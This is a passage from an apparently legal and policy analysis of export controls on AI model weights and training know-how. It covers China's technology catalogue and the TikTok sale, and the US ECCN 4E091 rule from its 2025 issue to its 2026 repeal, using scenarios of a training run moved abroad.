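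Licenses could restore access, but probably not quickly enough for a training run in progress. At the 2025 average of 62 days, a run with two months left would end before the engineers could return to it. The number of applications could also be a problem. If five laboratories each applied for 200 employees, the total would exceed the number of deemed-export licenses in the 2021 breakdown. BIS could issue one license covering many employees or process AI laboratories' applications first, but it would need to prepare for that before the control took effect.

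Internal access limits are more promising for weights than for training code. A laboratory can keep weights on a few guarded machines, let most engineers work with them only through programs, and reserve direct access for citizens and permanent residents. It already has good reason to do this to protect the weights from theft. Access to training code is much harder to restrict because engineers have to read and change the code to repair a run. Without access to it, foreign staff could not do most of the work they were hired for.

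The simplest remedy is to exempt deemed exports, as BIS did for chips. A government concerned mainly with offshore training would give up little by doing so, because the exemption would cover only releases inside the United States. Copying the checkpoint to Norway or explaining the recipe to a new team there would still be an export. The remaining risk is that a foreign engineer could learn the recipe lawfully in California, resign, and later explain it to a team abroad. She would still need a license to do so if the recipe were controlled, but BIS would be unlikely to find out about the conversation.

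## China's 2020 listing of recommendation algorithms and the TikTok sale

China put AI techniques on an export control list in August 2020, more than four years before the United States listed model weights. At the time, TikTok's Beijing-based owner, ByteDance, was negotiating to sell the video app's American business under pressure from the US government. The listing gave the Chinese government a say in whether the buyer could get TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the software that picks each user's next video.

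### Two sets of rules

*AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the law firm Han Kun for AI companies expanding abroad, describes two parallel sets of Chinese rules that only partly overlap. The Export Control Law, passed in October 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, including related technology and services. The older Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export cover other technology that the government wants to keep in the country or approve before it leaves. Under these regulations, the commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, which they first issued in 2001.

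The catalogue is much more varied than the US control list. Steptoe counted 150 categories in the version before 2020, some important to national security and others covering how to make certain teas or raise pandas. Dual-use technologies fall under the Export Control Law, as the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) repeated in its notice of the 2025 revision, *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025).

The regulations divide technology into three classes. Companies may not export prohibited technology, and they need a license to export restricted technology. They can export everything else without a license but have to register the contract afterwards, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

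Article 2 of the regulations defines a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation. This includes transferring patents, patent applications, or trade secrets, licensing patents, and providing technical services. A company can therefore export technology without selling it. For example, a Chinese developer whose engineers taught a foreign partner how to run a training process would be providing a technical service, and would need a license if the process were on the restricted list.

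The definition leaves unclear which transfers it covers. According to Han Kun's *Brief Analysis of China's Technology Export Management System*, businesses have tended to assume that the rules apply when a Chinese company transfers technology to a foreign one. The paper contrasts this with a literal reading, under which the rules could cover any technology created in China, even by a foreign company. The broader reading matters for a company that developed its technology in China but moves its headquarters abroad, as the AI start-up Manus later did. Steptoe also found it unclear whether the catalogue covers deemed exports to foreigners inside China.

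### The August 2020 revision

On August 28, 2020, the two ministries changed 53 items in the catalogue. They removed four prohibited and five restricted items, added 23 restricted ones and revised 21 others. The new items included 3D printing, drones and cryptographic security.

The AI techniques were not separate items among those 23. The ministries added them to an existing restricted item, "information processing technology", as five new entries. CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020), a translation by a research center at Georgetown University, gives them as:

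- speech synthesis;
- "artificial intelligence (AI) interactive interface technology", including speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice activation and "interactive understanding";
- automated scoring of spoken language;
- automated grading of printed and handwritten exams;
- "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis".

The last entry has no further explanation or technical parameters. Other translations call it "personalized information push service technology".

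The revision looked like a reply to Washington because President Trump had ordered ByteDance two weeks earlier to sell TikTok's US business within 90 days. The ministry said it had been collecting opinions since July 2018 and had last revised the list in 2008. Both accounts may be true, since the ministry could have spent years preparing the revision and still timed its release to respond to the order.

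### How a company gets approval

China Briefing's *Why is China Introducing New Export Controls?* describes a two-stage approval procedure. The exporter first applies to the commerce authorities, in practice the provincial department, which review the application with the science authorities and have 30 working days to decide. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent. The exporter may begin "substantive negotiation" with the foreign party and sign a contract only after receiving this letter.

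After signing, the exporter submits the contract and a list of the technical information it will hand over. Officials have 15 working days to check that the contract is authentic and decide on the license. The contract takes effect only on the day they issue the license. According to Han Kun, the letter of intent is valid for three years, and the parties need a new license if they change the main terms of the contract.

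The two reviews can take up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks. That is close to the 2025 average for a US license, though the Chinese figure is a legal limit and excludes time for negotiations.

The ban on early negotiation is hard to follow when the technology is only part of a larger deal, because a buyer and seller usually can't list the technologies that will change hands until they have discussed the deal in some detail. Han Kun reports that parties to mergers and investments therefore often reach an agreement first and apply for the technology license later. If they don't get the license, they renegotiate the price or call off the deal.

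### The sale that stalled

When the revision came out, ByteDance was already talking to at least two groups of buyers, one of Microsoft and Walmart and the other led by Oracle. Caixin's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for U.S. TikTok Takeover* (2020) reports that Cui Fan, a trade expert at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, suggested through the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance consider whether it had to suspend substantive negotiations. Cui argued that TikTok could not keep running smoothly after a sale unless ByteDance sold or licensed its core algorithms to the buyer. Either would be an export of technical services and would need approval.

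Cui was a professor, not an official, and CSET's translator took the choice of speaker as a sign that Beijing had not yet made a final decision. By quoting an academic, the government could signal that it might block the sale and still allow it later. ByteDance said on August 30 that it would comply with the new rules. According to media reports that Steptoe cites, Chinese officials also told the company that it must submit any deal for approval.

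Feng, Qu and Lee, in *China's new tech export restrictions further cloud US TikTok sale*, judged the approval timetable compatible with the American deadline of November 12. It would still have been very tight. If ByteDance had applied on August 31 and officials had used all 45 working days, the reviews alone would have lasted until about November 6.

By mid-September ByteDance had told Microsoft that the algorithm was not for sale, according to a Washington Post report cited by China Briefing. A buyer could have bought the American operations, users and brand, but would have had to build its own recommendation system. Neither group completed a purchase. US courts then blocked Trump's attempt to ban the app, and President Biden dropped the attempt in 2021.

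### The terms of the 2026 deal

Congress revived the issue in 2024 with a law that banned TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of it. The app went offline for several hours when the law's deadline arrived in January 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered that it keep running while his administration looked for a deal, according to The Times of Israel's *TikTok finalizes deal to create US entity and retrain algorithm, avoiding ban*. The US law required TikTok's American business to cut its ties to ByteDance's algorithm, but China had maintained that the algorithm must by law remain under Chinese control, according to Fortune (2026). An agreement was close in April 2025, but China withheld its approval after Trump announced new tariffs.

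The deal closed in January 2026. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) reports that American investors hold the majority of a new joint venture responsible for data security and content moderation. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, making it the largest single shareholder, and TikTok's existing US companies keep the advertising and e-commerce business.

ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the joint venture, which retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data. Oracle supervises the retraining. According to Trivium China, it is not fully clear who owns the algorithm. A license normally leaves ownership with the licensor, so ByteDance probably still owns the original, but it is unclear who owns the version retrained in the United States.

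Licensing technology to a foreign company is an export under Article 2, so the arrangement still needed Beijing's consent. *TikTok launches joint venture to maintain US operations* (So, 2026) reports that both governments approved it. The result suited ByteDance, and *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) compares it to a plan the company had proposed years before.

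The final deal came almost five and a half years after the listing, but the listing caused only part of that delay. For much of that time the US government was not forcing a sale, and ByteDance had its own commercial reasons to keep the algorithm. The listing most clearly affected the deal's terms, because it let Beijing refuse an outright sale of the algorithm, and the buyers settled for a license.

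The retraining resembles one way a developer could move a training run abroad. The joint venture produces new weights in the United States from American data, so it does not depend on the weights ByteDance trained. It still needs ByteDance's code and methods, which are what the catalogue controls. A developer that retrained a language model abroad would face the same restriction if its training methods were on the list.

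### Whether the 2020 entries cover language models

The ministries revised the catalogue again in 2023 and 2025. The July 2025 changes concerned battery materials, gallium, lithium and building techniques, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), and none dealt with AI. The 2020 entries are therefore still the catalogue's closest match for a language model.

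There is a case for reading the entry broadly. A chatbot is an AI interface that people interact with, and "interactive understanding" fairly describes what it does. The list of examples ends with "etc.", so it isn't exhaustive. Steptoe points out that several descriptions in the catalogue use generic terms such as "key technologies" without defining them, which leaves officials room to decide what they cover. Since the regulations also cover trade secrets, an official who accepted the broad reading could apply it to an unpublished training recipe as well as to a finished product.

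The narrow reading fits the text better. Most of the examples under "interactive interface technology" are about speech, and a language model can work entirely in text. The recommendation entry describes choosing content for a particular user, whereas a language model learns to predict text in general. A company that exported a voice assistant or a shopping recommender built on a language model might need a license for the speech or recommendation technology, but not necessarily for the underlying model. In October 2026, the ministries proposed adding large models to the catalogue, which suggests they did not think the existing entries covered such models, though they may have only wanted to remove doubt.

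The catalogue lists techniques, and it is unclear whether it also covers the weights that a technique produces. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports the commerce ministry's position that products made with listed technologies are generally not controlled. A developer could argue that its weights are such a product. That argument is difficult to maintain for large models, because the ministry's explanation of the October draft counts installing a restricted model on servers abroad as a technology export, and installing a model there means moving its weights.

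A developer with a business in China would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading without asking the ministry. 刘 and colleagues report that since 2025 regulators have looked more closely at transfers of core AI technology, not only at changes of ownership.

### A described technique instead of a threshold

Under the catalogue in force, a company needs approval to export any technology that matches a listed description, however much computation went into it. A small start-up's recommendation system is as restricted as ByteDance's, and a developer can't avoid the control by training a slightly smaller model. The US entry for model weights, by contrast, applied only to the closed models trained with the most computation.

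A control that describes a technique can also cover the code, written instructions and engineers' help needed to use it, so it is better suited than a control on weights to stopping a company from retraining its model abroad. But while a developer can calculate how much computation it has used, it may have to guess whether officials will regard its methods as "interactive understanding". Vague descriptions can deter lawful exports and also let a determined company argue that its technology is not covered.

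A US license requirement usually depends on the item's destination, but the Chinese catalogue applies to transfers to any foreign country. US law requires the license before the export, while the Chinese procedure requires a first approval before serious negotiations. The Chinese government can therefore learn of a planned transfer early if there is a foreign party to negotiate with. A developer moving a training run to its own data center abroad has no such party. It may also be unclear under the Chinese rules whether the move takes place through "trade, investment or cooperation", whereas US law plainly treats sending a file to one's own server abroad as an export.

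### The October 2026 draft

On October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until November 15.

The draft uses both descriptions and numerical thresholds. Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* gives examples of the draft's thresholds: more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capabilities among the world's top ten. Other entries cover models of any size, depending on their data and use. Companies could not export a large model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and would need a license to export one trained on "important data", the next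 most sensitive class. Exports of agents above a certain performance level would be restricted, or prohibited if the agents were mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

The ministry also explained which ways of taking a restricted model abroad would count as exports. The table follows Yicai Global's account.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
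| Serves foreign users through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not a technology export |
| Installs a lightweight version on users' devices | Not a technology export |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, but may qualify for an automatic license |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a license |
| Publishes the model as open source | May qualify for an automatic license; technology already public is exempt |

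The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once and lasts until the revised catalogue is in force. Companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, and the requirement also applies to exports they have begun but not finished. It covers sales of technology, licenses for use abroad, and cases where the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity. Wallstreetcn reported within a week that two leading AI developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then released open-source models and licensed their technology abroad.

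The automatic licenses are the most important part of the draft for a Chinese developer that wants to finish a training run in another country. The ministry intends them for Chinese companies that build and operate their own computing centers abroad, and for joint research that uses foreign resources. The draft would make it easy for a company to move a restricted model to its own cluster in Malaysia, but harder to transfer it to a Malaysian firm. It seems designed to keep Chinese technology under Chinese control, wherever the chips are. If Beijing wanted to stop a run, it would have to withhold the automatic license or forbid the training by other means.

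## The January 2025 US control on closed model weights

The first US control on model weights set a threshold based on the number of operations used in training, whereas China's catalogue describes techniques. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. It then told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule's entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, is still the only one the United States has ever put on its control list. Its text settles many questions about moving training abroad, including what happens when a run crosses the threshold after leaving the country.

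### How the entry counted training

The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". Parameters meant every value the model learns during training, including what are ordinarily called weights. Operations meant the mathematical operations of training, excluding data collection and selection.

The regulation shows the calculation for a simple network with N parameters. Passing one piece of data through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backward to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. In a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model with a trillion parameters, all active for every token, reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

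BIS chose computation as a stand-in for capability because research had found that models improve as developers use more of it. Developers also set a "compute budget" before they start, so they know roughly when a run will cross a threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability if they became available. At the time, it did not believe any existing model met the entry's criteria, according to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

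The count also included training after the main run, such as fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks. If a developer used 9×10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 1.5×10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the total was 1.05×10²⁶ and the entry covered the resulting model. The definition did not limit the count to operations in one country, so moving a run abroad did not reset it.

A further note covered developers who use one model to write training data for another. If more than 10 percent of the new model's training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the new model's total. If the older model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training that model as well. A new model trained with 8×10²⁵ operations could therefore count as 1.3×10²⁶ if more than 10 percent of its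 training used unpublished data from a private model that took 5×10²⁵ to train. Without this note, a developer could have passed on much of a controlled model's ability to a model trained with fewer operations and exported the new model freely.

### Open models and the rising floor

The entry did not cover published weights, whatever their size. BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

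A company could also train published weights further in private, and the result stayed outside the entry unless the extra training exceeded 2.5×10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2×10²⁵.) The regulation defines the reference amount only by pointing to "Note 2", which could mean either of two notes with that number. A developer could have published a half-finished checkpoint to get it out of the country free of control. But if finishing the model privately took several times 10²⁶ further operations, that training would have exceeded the allowance and brought the model back under the entry.

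In the last exclusion, BIS tied the threshold to the best open model. The entry did not cover closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match that open model on a range of common benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. If a new open model would take 3×10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold would rise from 10²⁶ to 3×10²⁶, and the entry would no longer cover closed models between the two figures. *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the threshold as able to "float upwards".

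Once raised, the floor could not fall. It would stay at 3×10²⁶ operations even if better methods later halved the compute needed to match the same open model, because BIS wanted developers to be able to rely on the exclusion. BIS created the exclusion because it reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

That reasoning has a weakness, because the exclusion compared models by training operations rather than capability. BIS acknowledged that closed developers had private methods for getting more capability from the same computation. A closed model trained with 2.5×10²⁶ operations could therefore outperform the best open model and still fall below a floor of 3×10²⁶.

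A developer could classify its own model using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a ruling. Such rulings can take more than six months, so a developer that asked during a training run might finish the run before it got an answer.

### The license requirement and its main exception

Exporting weights under ECCN 4E091 required a license for every destination, including close allies, as did reexporting them or transferring them within a foreign country. BIS wanted to review every transaction because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, and a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. Someone who holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, biological weapons.

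License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) then removed the requirement for most transfers that a US developer would want to make. It covered recipients headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These recipients could receive weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. An American company could send its weights to its own data center in Brazil or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) without applying for a license.

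The weights had to stay in a facility that met security standards, with compliance due by January 15, 2026. The standards covered:

- the building, which could have no windows in the server core and needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response;
- the machines, which could not hold any other organization's data;
- the staff, since people who had worked for the Chinese government or military could not enter unescorted, and former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting;
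- the network connections, each of which needed a limit on how fast data could leave.

The network standard let users reach the weights only through a narrow programming interface if the connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less. For a two-terabyte model, that would mean any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes per second. Engineers resuming a training run abroad might have found this restriction awkward, because they often need to copy and inspect whole checkpoints.

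AIA's certification and reporting duties applied to chips, so a developer did not have to tell BIS that it was sending weights abroad. Exporters had to submit a certificate to BIS for customers in partner countries who received a large quantity of chips, equivalent to about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. BIS would therefore have known about a large new cluster in Japan, but not necessarily that a developer had moved a partly trained model there.

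Transfers outside the exception needed a license, and the rule is inconsistent about how BIS would have judged applications. Its introduction first describes a presumption of denial for every application, but later gives the 18 partners a presumption of approval. The law firm summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* also reads the rule as giving them a presumption of approval. The regulation itself presumes denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered outside the listed countries, regardless of destination, and sets no presumption for other recipients.

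The difference between the introduction and the regulation, which is the binding text, could have decided some cases. An Indian company's office in Tokyo would have faced a presumption of approval under the introduction but a presumption of denial under the regulation. For an American company's data center in the UAE that failed the security standards, the introduction points to denial, while the regulation lets BIS decide either way.

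BIS also exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the listed countries from the deemed-export requirement, whatever the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen employed by an American laboratory could keep working on its largest models, but an intern or visiting researcher might not have qualified.

### Weights made abroad and the warning to cloud providers

A control limited to exports from the United States would not have covered weights that were never in the country. The rule therefore included a foreign direct product rule, which treated weights as a product of the computing cluster used to make them. Weights produced abroad came under US export law if they met the criteria of ECCN 4E091 and the cluster contained advanced chips that were themselves subject to the EAR.

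The US already had broad jurisdiction over those chips, and the same rule extended it to advanced chips going anywhere in the world. A Japanese company that trained a model in Osaka on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed US permission, or a license exception, to send the finished weights to Singapore. The weights would have remained subject to the control even if the company later fine-tuned or compressed them on uncontrolled equipment.

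Producing weights was not an export, however. The foreign direct product rule did not require a license to train a model abroad or to leave its weights on the training cluster. The license requirement applied when someone sent the weights to another country, gave them to another company or showed them to certain foreign staff.

For cloud providers, BIS kept its 2009 position on rented computing power and added Red Flag 28 to its list of warning signs that oblige an exporter to ask questions before proceeding. The flag applied when a provider helped train a model under ECCN 4E091 for a customer that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, outside the listed countries. The customer was likely to send the weights home, so the provider risked aiding a violation. The provider had to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, either apply for a license or tell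 the customer to get one.

BIS gave the example of a foreign company's US subsidiary renting an American cluster. The provider could train the model and hand over the weights within the United States, so neither step would be an export. The red flag let BIS hold the provider responsible for the export that was likely to follow. Providers that only let customers use a finished model over the internet faced no new restriction.

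### Limits on computing power abroad

The weight control was one part of a larger rule, whose chip provisions did more to determine where a company could train. Advanced chips needed a license worldwide, but License Exception AIA let companies from the listed countries receive them in those countries without one. The rule limited how many chips could go to the middle group of countries, which were neither listed partners nor under an arms embargo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025) notes that this group included Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which were both investing heavily in AI.

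A buyer in the middle group of countries could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Larger orders by ordinary buyers counted toward a national total of about 50,000 chips for 2025 to 2027. The White House's summary, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds that a government could double its country's total by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security.

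Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become "validated end users", a status BIS grants in advance after checking their security. With this status, a company from outside the listed countries could acquire up to about 320,000 chips in one country by 2027. BIS set the allowance so that such a company's clusters would stay about a year behind those needed for the most advanced models.

Companies from the listed countries could obtain a universal version of this status and build data centers in most of the world, subject to limits on how they distributed their computing power:

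- no more than 25 percent outside the listed countries;
- no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the list;
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could thus have put up to 500,000 of them abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could have been outside the listed countries, with no more than 70,000 in the UAE.

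These percentages applied only to companies with the universal status. A US developer that wanted to build only in Japan could have used AIA instead of applying for that status, and no percentage cap would have kept it from putting most of its chips there.

Validated companies also agreed not to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091, "in whole or in part", outside the listed countries without BIS authorization. They could fine-tune such a model there using up to 25 percent of the operations that had gone into the original. This condition restricted training itself, which export law rarely does, rather than the movement of files.

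### A run that crosses the threshold after moving

Suppose a California developer plans to train a closed model using 5×10²⁶ operations. It stops the run at 8×10²⁵, 16 percent of the way through, and copies the checkpoint to another country. Assume that the best open model hasn't raised the control's threshold above 10²⁶ operations and that the developer has used little data generated by its other models.

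At 8×10²⁵ operations the checkpoint is below the threshold, so ECCN 4E091 does not cover it. Coverage depends only on training already completed. The developer can therefore send the checkpoint to most countries without a license, even if its own planning documents show that the model will soon exceed the limit. If the whole run takes 100 days at a steady pace, the model crosses 10²⁶ operations four days after training resumes.

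In Japan, the new weights come under US export law at that point through the foreign direct product rule, because the Japanese cluster uses controlled chips. The developer doesn't need a license to continue while the weights stay in Japan. If it later copies them to California or to its own data center in Norway, AIA covers any transfer that needs authorization, provided the site is secure. A Japanese cloud provider could also have run the training. Providers that received chips under AIA had to promise not to train such models for companies based outside the listed countries, but that promise doesn't cover this developer because it is American.

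The chips make the result different for a US-owned cluster in the UAE. The checkpoint can still leave California without a license, but a cluster owner with validated status needs authorization from BIS before using the cluster to train a model that the entry covers. The developer might argue that this condition applies only from 10²⁶ operations. BIS could reply that "in whole or in part" also covers the first four days, because the developer is already training part of such a model. An owner that ignored the condition could lose its status, future chip licenses or both, and face other penalties.

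The rule set no matching condition for clusters that a company built under ordinary licenses, although BIS could have written one into a license. Such clusters would have been small. An H100 performs very roughly 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, the 1,700 chips a buyer could import in a year without a license would take almost 20 years to perform the remaining 4.2×10²⁶ operations. The full national total of 50,000 chips would take about eight months if the developer had all of them to itself.

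The same US-owned site could lawfully store the finished model. If the developer completed the run in the United States, it could send the weights to the UAE under AIA and serve customers from there. It could also have completed the first 4×10²⁶ operations in California and the last 10²⁶ in the UAE, because 10²⁶ is exactly 25 percent of 4×10²⁶. BIS would have had to accept that the last part was fine-tuning and not a continuation of the same run.

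The rule is strictest if the developer comes under a new parent company headquartered in the UAE and tries to give that company the model. When training has used 8×10²⁵ operations, the developer can send the parent a checkpoint without a license. A few days later, when training reaches 10²⁶ operations, the developer needs a license, and BIS presumes denial. License Exception AIA is unavailable because the parent is headquartered in the UAE. The same restrictions would apply to transferring the weights to the parent from a US-owned site within the UAE.

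A parent that received the checkpoint in time would still need somewhere to train. American cloud providers would have to treat it as a red flag, and providers in Japan could not use chips received under AIA to train the model for it. If the parent had validated status, it would need authorization to train past the threshold in the UAE. If it already owned enough controlled chips, it could finish the run there, and the weights would then come under US law. It would need a license to share them with a Saudi partner, which BIS would probably refuse. It could send them to a Japanese company with a secure facility, because AIA depends on who receives the weights, not who sends them.

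| Where the run goes | Sending the checkpoint at 8×10²⁵ | Training past 10²⁶ | Sending the checkpoint after 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own site in Japan | No license | No license | AIA, if the site is secure |
| A US-owned cluster in the UAE | No license | BIS authorization if the owner has validated status | AIA, if the site is secure |
| A new parent company in the UAE | No license | BIS authorization if the parent has validated status; few cloud providers available | License, with a presumption of denial |

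The new parent also makes the California company's position less certain. AIA's wording for weights covers a recipient if either it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. A laboratory that kept its head office in San Francisco would meet that test, but BIS's introduction excludes any recipient whose ultimate parent is headquartered outside those countries. The staff exemption uses the same "either" wording, so the laboratory could argue that its foreign engineers may keep working with the weights. A cautious company would have asked BIS before relying on that argument.

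The note on generated data could also make the control apply earlier. If the developer had generated more than a tenth of the training data with an older private model that took 5×10²⁵ operations to train, the checkpoint would already count as at least 1.3×10²⁶ operations when it left California. Moving it to Japan would then require AIA, and sending it to the UAE parent would require a license from the start.

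### What the entry left out

ECCN 4E091 covered only model parameters. It did not cover training code, data or the training recipe, even if a developer had used them to produce a controlled model. The control list has separate entries for advanced computers, the software to develop or produce them, and the related know-how, but BIS did not write companion entries of this kind for weights.

BIS explained the choice by arguing that a rival with the code and architecture still could not use a model without its weights, and could not train new weights without thousands of advanced chips. The argument is sound for a foreign group that lacks a cluster, but weaker for a developer that owns one abroad and could retrain the model there from its own code and recipe. The security standards show that BIS knew the recipe was valuable, since they required validated data centers to protect "proprietary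 techniques used for advanced AI training" as strictly as the weights.

The optimizer state is harder to classify. The entry covered "any value learned during training", and BIS could have argued that this included the optimizer's running averages. A developer could have answered that the averages are not learned values, because the finished model doesn't use them to produce an answer, and that the regulation equates parameters with model weights. The developer's reading seems more natural, but it wouldn't have helped much. Many training programs store a high-precision copy of the weights with the optimizer state, and the entry would have covered that copy. The averages are also of little use without the weights they belong to.

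### Diversion, theft and relocation

BIS wrote the control mainly to keep weights from China, other embargoed countries and terrorist groups. It worried about theft from foreign data centers and about Chinese companies that used subsidiaries in third countries to buy chips. It also wanted time to study each new generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread widely. It did not control smaller models because developers already stored their weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes the rule as an effort to prevent diversion, covering cloud access and stolen weights as well as chips.

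Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States or close allies' territory, so that it "does not get offshored", according to The New York Times' *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I* (2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly reports that the rule's designers wanted the largest clusters and most powerful systems to remain in the United States and a small group of allied countries, while most other trade continued freely.

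Those aims are compatible because the administration objected much more to some destinations than to relocation itself. Its restrictions would have been a real obstacle to an American developer training in the Gulf, but it largely permitted moving a training run to Japan, Norway or the United Kingdom.

This was a significant gap for a government trying to enforce a stop order. The rule relied on American companies to keep others from obtaining their weights, and it had no provision for a company that wanted to move its own model out of the US government's reach. A laboratory under a stop order could have copied a checkpoint of any size to a secure site in Japan without asking BIS, unless the order itself forbade it. BIS could have closed that route by narrowing AIA, for example to exclude checkpoints from runs that the government had halted, but only if it did so before the developer sent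 the files.

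## The withdrawal of the US rule in May 2025 and the controls that remained

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the January rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Commerce called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by the risk-data company Kharon.

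Commerce promised a formal notice of the repeal and, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), a replacement rule "in the future". It criticized the original rule as a whole and gave no separate reason for dropping the control on model weights.

### Eighteen months on the books

The May 2025 press release announcing the withdrawal could not repeal the regulation, so ECCN 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 19, 2026. For those 18 months, companies had to decide how seriously to take it.

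Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office whether Commerce had followed the proper procedure. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the order not to enforce the January rule was itself a rule, which an agency must submit to Congress before it can take effect. Commerce had argued that the announcement was only the first step toward a repeal. GAO accepted this for the repeal but found that the order to enforcement staff, which Commerce had not submitted to Congress, was final. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the January rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters of model weights to keep checking their transactions against it.

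Suppose that in March 2026 a US developer gave a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) the weights of a closed model that the entry covered, without the license the regulation required. Pillsbury points to two risks in such a case. The first is that the government has five years to act on a violation, so until November 2031 a later administration could pursue transfers made in the entry's last days. The second is General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids people to sell, store, use or service an item that they know was exported illegally. An American cloud provider that hosted the weights for the UAE company could break that rule without having exported anything itself.

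Deleting the entry does not bar prosecution for earlier violations. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of beef sellers under a price regulation that the government had revoked before it indicted them. A case over model weights would still be hard to win. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation, and the developer could show that it had relied on a public announcement by the responsible agency. The government would also have to prove what the rule's floating threshold was on the day of the transfer, and an agency that was not enforcing the rule had little reason to determine it.

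The announcement also left companies unsure about a control that Commerce wanted to keep. Since 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. The January rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain, so companies asked whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule. BIS did not confirm until May 2026 that the requirement still applied. By then, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it was unclear how many chips had gone to such companies.

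### The formal repeal

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips completed the repeal. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, lists what BIS deleted: the entry itself, the direct product rule for weights made abroad, the red flag for cloud providers, License Exception AIA, and the definition of "model weights". The new rule replaces parts of the old chip controls but has no replacement for the control on weights.

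According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the direct product rule for advanced chips, which still applies worldwide. A chip made in Taiwan with American technology therefore remains subject to US export law in a Norwegian data center, even though BIS does not currently require a license to send it there.

BIS could bring the weight control back quickly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the usual duty to consult the public first, and the November rule took effect three days after BIS put it on public display, whereas the January 2025 rule gave developers four months to comply. A developer could still send model weights abroad within three days, since a one-gigabit connection carries the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model in about four and a half hours.

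### The argument over controlling weights

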